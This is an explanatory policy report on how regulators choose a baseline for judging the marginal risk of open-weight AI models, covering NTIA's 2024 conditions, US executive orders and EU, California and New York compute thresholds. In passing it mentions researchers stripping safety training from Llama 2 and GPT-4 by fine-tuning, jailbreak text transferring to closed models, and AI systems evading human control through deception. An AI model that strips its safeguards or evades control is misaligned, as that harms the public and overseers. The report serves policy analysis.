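# Which baseline should AI regulation use to judge the added risk of open-weight models?

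## What is a comparison baseline, and why does a regulator need one?

A comparison baseline is the existing situation a regulator uses to measure how much risk a new product adds. In artificial intelligence, the choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the misuse people fear from these models, from email fraud to biological weapons, was possible before they existed, and other AI models may already help with it. The added risk of a release therefore depends on which existing risks the regulator includes in the baseline.

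This report covers foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to an input. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, and open-weight if the developer publishes the weights, even if the code and training data stay secret. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 are open-weight models.

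Publishing a model's weights helps researchers and small firms that could never afford to train such a model, but the developer loses control of it. According to a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and the developer cannot take the model back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the science on general-purpose AI, notes that even Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of its day, fits on a USB stick.

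### Absolute and marginal risk

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, measures risk as expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added together. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 billion, for example, counts as $10 million. A model's risk in this sense changes with the conditions in which people use it.

Absolute risk is the whole of that expected harm, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is a difference:

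**marginal risk = expected harm in the world with the release − expected harm in the baseline world**

The two risks being compared must cover the same kind of harm over the same period. The baseline can be the present world, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also allow hypothetical baselines, such as a world in which the developer offers the model only through a service it controls. The added risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

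An invented example shows how much absolute and marginal risk can differ. Suppose email fraud costs a country $1,000 million a year, and a developer then releases an open-weight model that writes convincing fraudulent emails. Criminals switch to it because it is free, and investigators trace $400 million of the next year's losses to its use. But most of those criminals would have committed fraud anyway with their old tools, so total losses rise only to $1,010 million. The absolute risk of email fraud is $1,010 million, and the marginal risk of the release is $10 million. The $400 million that newspapers would most likely report is neither the absolute nor the marginal risk.

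Now suppose another release makes a once-rare kind of voice fraud practical, and losses from it rise from $2 million to $52 million. The absolute risk is about a twentieth of that in the email case, but the marginal risk, $50 million, is five times as large.

Stating these differences in dollars also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms rather than as percentages, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

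### Why the comparison is between worlds

An attacker uses the best tool available, so a new model adds risk only if it gives the attacker a better chance of success than the best existing tool. Comparing two models to see which is more dangerous would be simpler, but it doesn't measure this added risk. Suppose the best existing tool gives an attacker a 12% chance of success. If a newly released model would give the same attacker a 9% chance, the release adds nothing because the attacker will ignore it, although testing the model on its own would show a worrying 9%. If the new model gives 15%, it adds three percentage points, not fifteen. If *p* is the chance of success with the best existing tool and *q* is the chance with the new model, the gain is max(*p*, *q*) − *p*.

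"Best" here has to mean best for that attacker. A closed model may score higher on every test and still be of little use to someone whose requests the provider refuses and whose account it closes. A weaker open-weight model with its safeguards removed could then improve that person's chances a good deal. But a regulator cannot assume that closed models are out of criminals' reach. Kapoor and colleagues warn that attackers often get around a provider's safeguards and that some misuse is hard to recognise. For example, a criminal looking for flaws in software and an engineer trying to fix them may send a closed model the same request.

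The baseline also includes existing defences. Filters for fraudulent email, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message, so some of what a new model could do in a laboratory never causes harm.

Two cases that the same researchers worked through in February 2024 show what the comparison involves. One was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had programs for this, defenders used the same programs, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They judged the marginal risk low. Their judgment covered the models of early 2024 and rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, so it cannot be applied to today's models without reassessment.

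The other case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. This harm also predated open image models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 such images of women. The researchers still found a considerable marginal risk. People could retrain open image models to depict a particular person, after which someone with no skill could produce the pictures. The safeguards that a closed provider can enforce were also easy to bypass in open models. So the marginal risk can be large even when an older tool for the same harm exists, if that tool is slow or hard to use.

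*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes limits to the best-tool reasoning. The reasoning works badly for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, harm grows with the number of people who consult it, so a second, equally dangerous chatbot adds harm whenever it brings in new users. The reasoning can also fail for deliberate misuse, because an attacker may combine two models with different strengths and do more with the pair than with either alone. A regulator can safely conclude that an attacker gains nothing from a new model only if it is a substitute for something the attacker can already get.

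### From the executive order to a claimed consensus

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. It did not specify a baseline, and marginal risk had not yet become the usual way to discuss open weights.

Six weeks later, on December 13, Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief that mentions the order, supplied two baselines, closed models and older technology such as search engines. It called marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase risk relative to these baselines, the critical question. It found that the evidence of marginal risk remained quite limited, though the risk was better documented for sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults.

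The government then asked about both comparisons in a public consultation, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in the Federal Register on February 26, 2024. It asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and with those of other software and information resources. The longer paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors, several of whom had written the brief, is dated the following day. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, says that the paper's six-step method for assessing marginal risk follows the brief's recommendation.

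In its July 2024 report, NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk and set three conditions that a risk had to meet to count. It noted that commenters generally agreed with this approach, and its broad list of them includes Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. GitHub, the software-hosting company, had already told the agency that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

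President Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, but by then the concept of marginal risk had spread well beyond it. That same month, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that "high-level consensus has emerged" that the risks of greater openness should be judged in terms of marginal risk. It added that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of total risk they will tolerate, since small additions could otherwise accumulate until someone released an unacceptably dangerous model. The report also acknowledged that most current research did not measure the marginal risk of open models.

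The 2026 report was more reserved than the previous year's. It presented marginal risk as one approach to evaluating open releases, and emphasized how hard it is to estimate how a system will affect risk once people are using it. It repeated the warning that small increases in risk can add up.

"Consensus" was in any case an overstatement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published two months after the claim, calls it bad risk management to make an open-weight release depend on a comparison with earlier open-weight releases. Yet it recommends comparing what people can do with AI against what they can do without it. Sources roughly agree on using a baseline, but not on which one. The definitions from Stanford HAI, Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA and the 2025 safety report all allow a comparison with closed models *or* other technology, so people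 can accept any of them and still measure added risk from different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a world where attackers make no significant use of AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models use a variety of baselines, including human performance, though many use none. As late as November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

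### Why not regulate absolute risk directly?

A regulator needs a baseline partly to treat similar products fairly. An open-weight model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and so can a search engine. A rule based only on what the model can do would restrict the model but not the search engine, though the public might be no safer. NTIA valued marginal risk because it helps prevent restrictions on open models that are unduly stricter than those on systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

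The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the risks of both need managing. European transport regulation has a similar principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues, who cite it, doubt that any regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. In transport, the baseline sets a minimum standard of safety and does not excuse a company for matching the worst performer.

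A regulator also needs a baseline because absolute risk is very hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there are few past cases from which to calculate their probability. A comparison can still be informative. Suppose *N* groups a year attempt some attack, each success does harm *H*, and a release raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*. The absolute risk is then *NqH* and the marginal risk is *N*(*q* − *p*)*H*. Researchers cannot observe *N* and may only be able to guess at *H*. But they can estimate *p* and *q* by giving volunteers a harmless stand-in for the task, some without the model and some with it. If the volunteers with the model succeed twice as often, that is useful to know even when *N* is unknown.

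It does not settle what a regulator should do, though. A doubling from 1% to 2% matters far more if a thousand groups are trying than if one is. The baseline simplifies the estimate by excluding any harm that the release leaves unchanged, but the regulator still needs *N* and *H*, the hardest unknowns, to express marginal risk in lives or dollars.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for comparison when the true outcomes become known late or never. It considers an organisation that replaces an existing process with an AI system, where comparison is simpler because the old process goes away. An open-weight model instead adds to the tools that attackers already have, so an assessor must also work out who will use it and what they would otherwise have used.

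Some dangers have no baseline risk to subtract. An AI system escaping human control, for example, has no comparable risk in a world without such systems, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats these scenarios as having no baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise says that marginal risk usually suits dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and not those it creates. When the baseline risk is zero, marginal and absolute risk are equal. This holds only if the baseline excludes AI systems that could already escape control. If a regulator includes them, the next such system can appear to add little risk.

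## What separates dual-use from other foundation models, and closed from open-weight ones?

NTIA classifies models by what they can do ("dual-use" or not) and by who can get their weights ("closed" or "open-weight"). A dual-use model can be closed or open-weight, and so can any other model, which gives four kinds in total.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Dual-use** | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI, 2023) |
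| **Not dual-use** | GPT-3, 6.7-billion-parameter version (OpenAI, 2020) | GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) |

Both models in the bottom row are too small to be dual-use. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and the definition requires at least "tens of billions". OpenAI published GPT-2's weights but not GPT-3's. In the top row, NTIA called Mixtral a dual-use model with widely available weights. Mythos belongs there because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, which led Anthropic to offer it only to selected partners. Anthropic keeps the model's size secret, but a leading model of 2026 almost certainly has tens of billions of parameters.

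The top row covers a wide range of capabilities. Mixtral was a good model for 2023, but it could not do most of what Mythos does. A regulator who chooses "closed dual-use models" as a baseline still has to decide which models to include.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from President Biden's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

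The definition covers only models that are trained on broad data and useful in a wide range of contexts. It excludes a program that only detects credit card fraud, whatever harm someone could do with it. The order also described dual-use models as "generally" using self-supervision, meaning that they learn by predicting parts of their data, such as the next word of a text, without people labelling each example.

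The model must also contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", which are, for practical purposes, the weights. The phrase literally means 20 billion or more, but NTIA's example of a model outside the definition had fewer than 10 billion, which suggests a threshold of 10 billion. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 is large enough under the second reading but not the first. It can also be unclear which parameters to count. Mixtral has about 47 billion but uses only about 13 billion at each step, because different parts of the model handle different pieces of text.

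The most important element is danger. The model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
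- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

The order set no test score for a high level of performance. The weapons example also needs its own baseline, because judging whether a model lowers a barrier requires knowing how high the barrier already is.

Finally, a model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users away from its dangerous abilities. A hosted model that can plan a cyberattack but refuses every request to do so is still dual-use, because the ability remains in the weights. This clause keeps capability separate from access. Without it, the same weights could count as harmless on the developer's servers and as dangerous once someone had downloaded them and trained the refusals away.

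Separately from its definition, the order set a computing threshold for which companies had to report to the government about their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. The Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as additions or multiplications). A computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, the size at which clusters themselves had to be reported, would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to perform that many.

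For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. These models do not clearly meet the definition's requirement for broad data, so the reporting rule may have covered some models that the definition did not.

The definition lost its legal force in January 2025, when Executive Order 14148 rescinded the order containing it (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The definition still matters for baselines because NTIA's comparison relies on it.

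### The lines that laws draw now

The European Union, California and New York all use training computation to decide which models their AI laws cover.

| Law | Category | Threshold, in training operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | More than 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 |
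| California SB 53 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | More than 10^26 |

A model can be over one of these lines and under another. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well over the EU's line for systemic risk but well under the American ones.

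The EU's compute thresholds are rebuttable presumptions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for the AI Act, a model above 10^23 operations may exceptionally fall outside the general-purpose category if it lacks generality, and a model below that threshold may fall inside if it performs a wide range of tasks well. A developer whose model reaches 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

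California's cut-off is firmer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, gives a single computing threshold for frontier models and counts later fine-tuning (further training on new data) towards it. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis of *SB 53*, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by excluding models below the computing threshold and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. The legislature conceded in the final text that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

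New York has rewritten its definition of a frontier model once. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, reports that the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original definition required more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

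The current definition in New York's RAISE Act covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that a revenue test has replaced the computing test for large developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

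President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), identifies "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities rather than by parameters or training computation. It instructs agencies to develop a classified test of those capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to determine which models are covered. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Testing a capability directly comes closer to measuring danger than counting training operations does, but this test covers only cyber risks, and outsiders cannot check a classified threshold.

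In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies the framework for these reviews but did not publish it. According to sources cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), it reserves the label "covered frontier model" for closed models with state-of-the-art performance that could threaten national security. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open-weight models were exempt. If these accounts are right, the framework merges the two scales. A dual-use model remained dual-use under the 2023 definition when its developer published the weights, whereas the new definition would exclude any open-weight model, however good it is at hacking.

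Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the exemption seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, the near-frontier open-weight releases from China's Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The exemption may not last, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models it covers.

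### Why size and computation are only proxies

A parameter count measures a model's size rather than what it has learned. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens. It later trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion. By the rule of thumb, the two took similar amounts of computation to train, 8.4 × 10^23 operations for the larger model and 7.2 × 10^23 for the smaller, but only the larger one could meet the definition in the 2023 order. A size limit works especially badly over time because new small models often outperform older large ones.

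Training computation is a better guide because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, but it doesn't directly measure what the model can do. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the EU guidelines' example of a model that exceeds 10^23 operations but is competent only at transcribing speech. It is more worrying when a capable model falls below the threshold. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one at a fraction of the cost, which is presumably why New York's original act covered distilled models separately. The biological threshold in the 2023 order also reflected a judgment that some training data deserves attention at far lower levels of computation.

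These errors can distort a baseline. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters can already help someone carry out an attack. A regulator who sorts models by size will put it in the "non-dual-use" comparison group with search engines, and will subtract whatever help it gives from the risk of the next release. Sorting by ability would instead count that help as part of the risk.

Legislators still use computation because it is practical. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. AGORA's copy of the law lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation does well on all three criteria. A developer can plan how much computation it will use before training, but can't test for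 dangerous abilities until it has a model. The EU's approach is the most sensible of those described here, because it uses computation to decide which models to examine more closely and lets evidence about abilities change that decision in either direction.

### From hosted use to public download

Access also varies in degree. In the Federal Register notice that opened its 2024 consultation, NTIA acknowledged that neither "openness" nor "wide availability" had a clear definition, and described gradients from fully closed to fully open.

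Hosted use is the most restrictive kind of public access. People type requests into a website, or send them from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the model's answers. The developer can filter requests, keep records and close accounts.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer supplies examples and the developer trains a customized version on its own servers, so the customer can change how the model behaves without receiving the weights. NTIA cites *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), in which researchers used this access to undo safeguards in a closed model.

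Vetted access limits use to people or organisations the developer has approved. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, Anthropic gave Mythos to a handful of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak. The government, according to the same report, has begun to decide who gets the latest models, a decision the companies used to make. A developer can also give vetted researchers the weights themselves, which is a much larger step because any of those researchers could copy the weights.

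In a staged release, a developer widens access over time and watches for problems before going further. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. Research on how a model affects society can take weeks, months or years, as NTIA notes, so a developer may learn little from a short delay between stages.

Other developers publish weights under a licence that restricts how people may use or redistribute them. Licences can deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but NTIA warns that they can be hard to enforce, and a criminal has little reason to obey one. The most open option is unrestricted public download. Mistral AI released Mixtral through BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central company can stop the distribution.

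These arrangements differ both in who gets access and in what those people receive, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. Millions of people might use one model through a website while only a dozen laboratories hold the weights of another, but those laboratories can do much more with their model. For misuse, it matters most whether an attacker can get the weights.

### What changes when weights are public

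NTIA identified three consequences of making weights widely available. First, outsiders can modify the model. They can fine-tune it, store its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory, remove parts of it, or merge it with other models. This usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. A hospital can adapt a model to its own records, and a criminal can remove a model's refusals and share the altered version with people who could not have made it themselves.

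Second, the developer loses control and oversight. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on.

Third, people can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending their data to the developer, which matters to banks and hospitals with confidential records.

This last effect is weaker for larger models. A model that fits on a laptop can run unobserved, but people are more likely to run a very large one in a commercial data centre. NTIA says this affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. A cloud company could refuse to host a model, for example, though that would not stop an attacker with enough hardware of their own. An open-weight model is therefore not equally available to everyone, and a regulator assessing its risk needs to know which attackers could afford to run it.

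### Hard cases

In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within days someone had put the weights online, where anyone could download them. A regulator measuring what attackers can already do should count leaked weights as open, because the developer's intentions don't affect who can use them.

But not every leak makes a model public. If a spy agency steals weights and keeps them secret, the model is in effect open-weight for that agency but still closed to every other attacker. Even files on the public internet may reach few people. GitHub pointed out in its comment to NTIA that most content posted online stays obscure unless platforms help people find it.

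A company can also build a closed product on an open-weight base model by training the public weights further and selling access to the result without publishing its changes. A regulator has to assess the two separately because only the base is open-weight. An attacker can already use the base without going through the company. The product's only new abilities are those the company has added, and the company can still control access to them.

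The law may not treat such a company as the model's developer. In the EU, according to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 9 × 10^25 operations and the company adds 2 × 10^25, the addition is 22% of the original, which is below the EU's threshold. In California, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would seem to make the product a frontier model, but the company might still not be a frontier developer, because that definition concerns the computation a developer has itself used. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers.

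People often use "open source" to mean open-weight, which causes further confusion. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the White House framework, describes open-weight models as open source in a broad sense. The EU's open-source exemption is stricter, as the European Commission requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model without monetisation, along with public information about its architecture and use. Models that qualify are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

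Llama 3 shows the difference between open-weight and open-source models. Its weights are available for download, but Meta's licence forbids certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so it is hard to call the model open source in the EU's sense. Whether a model is open source matters for competition and research, but it is little help to a regulator assessing misuse, because an attacker who has the weights doesn't need the training data or a permissive licence.

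### Is the line between open and closed arbitrary?

These cases suggest an objection to building rules around the distinction. If access varies by degrees, any line between open and closed may be arbitrary. Users can get around a closed model's safeguards with carefully worded requests, and some can fine-tune it. Open-weight models may come with restrictive licences or need expensive hardware. Open models can also affect the security of closed ones. The Federal Register notice cites 2023 research in which attack text that defeated the safeguards of open models also worked against ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. On this view, a regulator should assess each model's actual controls and pay less attention to whether it is called open or closed.

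The best reply is that publishing weights is irreversible. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, made this point in its comment to NTIA. A developer can tighten any form of hosted access later by adding a filter, ending a fine-tuning service or shutting the model down. Even if the steps along the range of access are small, the developer cannot recall weights that the public has downloaded.

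A government can cut off access to a model while the developer still holds the weights. In June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* dates the directive to three days after the company launched Fable 5. Had Anthropic published the weights, the directive could have stopped the company from distributing them further, but it could not have stopped people from using copies they already had.

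The value of being able to withdraw a model depends on how much developers fail to discover before release. Suppose a model has an unnoticed ability that criminals use to do $2 million of damage a month, and researchers discover it after three months. If the model is hosted and the developer then shuts it down, the damage stops at $6 million. If the weights are public and criminals use them for three years in total, the damage reaches $72 million. Better defences or a newer tool that makes the model obsolete could reduce that figure. But if the developer had known about the ability before release, it could have avoided the harm in either case by not releasing the model.

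Closed models can also cause harm that their developers cannot undo. Shutting down a hosted model does not erase what users have already learned from it or the software they have written with it, and another company may have used its answers to train a different model. A thief can also make a closed model public. Still, the developer of a closed model can correct some mistakes after release, which matters more when the model is more dangerous. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2's weights after publishing them, for example, but it has had little reason to do so.

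## How did the US government's 2024 report define the baseline?

NTIA did not choose a single baseline. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency's July 2024 report to the president, a risk had to meet three conditions to count as marginal:

- Closed models: the risk differs in magnitude between dual-use models with widely available weights and "such models without widely available weights".
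- Ordinary tools: the risk is greater for dual-use models than for non-AI technology, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the dual-use definition.
- Released weights: the risk comes from models whose weights will become public in the future, over and above the risk from weights already public.

Benefits had to meet the same conditions.

Suppose an attacker succeeds at some task 4% of the time with ordinary tools, 7% with the open-weight models already released and 9% with closed models. A new open-weight model that raises the success rate to 12% meets every condition because it exceeds all three of these rates. One that raises it to 8% does not, even though that is twice the rate with ordinary tools, because closed models already give the attacker a better chance.

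The conditions determine whether a risk counts, but not how large it is. The model that gives the attacker a 12% chance of success improves those chances by eight percentage points over ordinary tools, five over released weights and three over closed models. NTIA did not say which figure to report. If the attacker can use all of these tools, the model adds three percentage points.

NTIA's general definition of marginal risk is looser because it allows a comparison with closed models "or" other technologies. An assessor could meet it by showing that a model is more dangerous than a search engine, which would satisfy only part of one condition. Citing the report for "marginal risk" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which wording they mean.

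NTIA said that the released-weights condition mattered most for policies that restrict the publication of weights, since withholding a future model cannot remove an ability that people have already downloaded. A regulator considering better email filters or tighter controls on laboratory materials could largely ignore the condition. In the terms of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a comparison with released weights uses a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available, while a comparison with search engines and other older tools uses a pre-AI baseline.

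### Three cases

The table applies the conditions to three hypothetical releases.

| What the new open-weight model can do | Riskier than closed models? | Riskier than ordinary tools? | Riskier than released weights? | Marginal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money | Slightly, if closed services block some criminals | Slightly at most, since people and small models write them too | No, if released models write equally well | No |
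| Something that released weights can already do equally well | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
| Carry out a new kind of cyberattack that closed services can restrict | Yes, while the restrictions work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The phishing result seems to conflict with NTIA's own statement, citing Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant cyber risk that open weights added in the near term. Both can be right, because the first open-weight models to write fluent email may have added risk that the next one doesn't. The result also depends on how narrowly the assessor describes the ability. "Writing a phishing email" fails the test, but "holding a week-long conversation with a victim in the victim's own dialect" might pass if no released model can do it.

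In the second case, the ability may still be causing serious harm. The conditions show only that blocking another model with the same ability would not prevent that harm.

The cyberattack case counts as a marginal risk because a closed provider's defences, such as screening requests, do not apply when people run the weights themselves. NTIA cited researchers who had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. But if criminals learned to get around the closed service's restrictions just as easily, the open release would no longer count as a marginal risk, even though the world would be more dangerous than before.

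### A danger that open and closed models share

The last example shows the most serious weakness in the conditions. Suppose ordinary tools give a novice a 1% chance of making some weapon, and a new generation of models, both open and closed, raises it to 5%. The danger is five times as great, but under the closed-model condition the open-weight models add no risk.

In 2024, NTIA stated that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could already find on the internet. That finding is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

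An added risk of zero makes sense as the answer to a narrow question. President Biden had asked about open-weight models in particular in his order, and NTIA wanted to know whether they needed their own rules. If open and closed models are equally dangerous, a rule for open models alone would be hard to justify, though a rule for both might still be necessary.

NTIA recognized this problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not justify an unsafe open release. But the warning is separate from the conditions, and NTIA did not specify how serious a shared danger must be to require action. An official who applied only the conditions could find no added risk and take no action.

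### Two meanings of "closed"

The closed-model condition, "such models without widely available weights," is also ambiguous. It could mean the same model, offered only through a service its developer controls, or rival closed models that people can already use.

The two readings can give different results. Suppose a new model gives attackers a 12% chance of success if its developer publishes the weights, and 5% if the developer hosts it behind good safeguards. A rival company already sells access to a poorly guarded model that also gives attackers a 12% chance. Publishing the weights adds seven percentage points of risk compared with hosting the same model, but none compared with what the rival already sells.

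NTIA used two different baselines in its report. It compared open dual-use models with competing closed models when it judged that open models might not make political deepfakes substantially worse, because people could already produce them with closed models. For example, someone used a proprietary voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in calls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. When NTIA discussed restricting weights, however, one option was to let the public use only hosted models, which suggests comparing publishing a model's weights with hosting the same model.

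OpenAI later used yet another version of "closed" to assess its own open-weight release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by the company's researchers, compares the release with a "helpful-only" version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. A helpful-only model answers requests that the public version would refuse. The paper treats it as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the public model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If real attackers get less than that, this baseline is too high and makes the open release look safer than it is.

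A regulator deciding on a single release needs parts of both readings. If the developer hosts the model instead of publishing it, its safeguards will stop some attackers, but those attackers can still turn to rival models. The baseline should therefore include both the hosted version and the rival models that attackers can use.

### A comparison that depends on a definition

The ordinary-tools condition is about whether dual-use models are riskier than models outside the dual-use definition. But a model falls inside that definition partly because it is good at dangerous tasks. If that were the only criterion, every model that gave serious help with those tasks would be dual-use, leaving only models that gave little help for comparison. A regulator would learn hardly more from comparing a release with them than from comparing it with a search engine.

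The definition's size requirement prevents the comparison from being completely circular, but it also excludes small models, however dangerous they are. NTIA conceded that many highly capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, its cutoff, and that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

One of NTIA's firmest findings was that open models used to make sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults increased marginal risk over both closed models and existing technologies. But its example, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, and the agency wrote that no open-weight text-to-image model had more than 10 billion. Models too small to meet the dual-use definition were therefore already causing the harm. The finding fails the ordinary-tools condition unless dual-use models made that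 harm worse.

The condition still supports NTIA's sensible point that restricting only large models would not stop people from making these images with small ones. But the harm may be serious, and regulators may have reason to address small models too. NTIA made one exception, for biological design tools, which are AI models that help scientists design things such as proteins and DNA sequences. It argued that sufficiently capable ones deserved attention at any size.

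The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, gave NTIA a better reason to include small models in the baseline. It argued that some carry similar risks and would be much harder, if not impossible, to control. That argument is about which models people can already get, which a regulator can check without first deciding which ones meet the dual-use definition. If a dangerous small model is already public, comparing a new release with models whose weights are already public accounts for it, so the separate comparison with non-dual-use models adds little.

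### What the commenters agreed on

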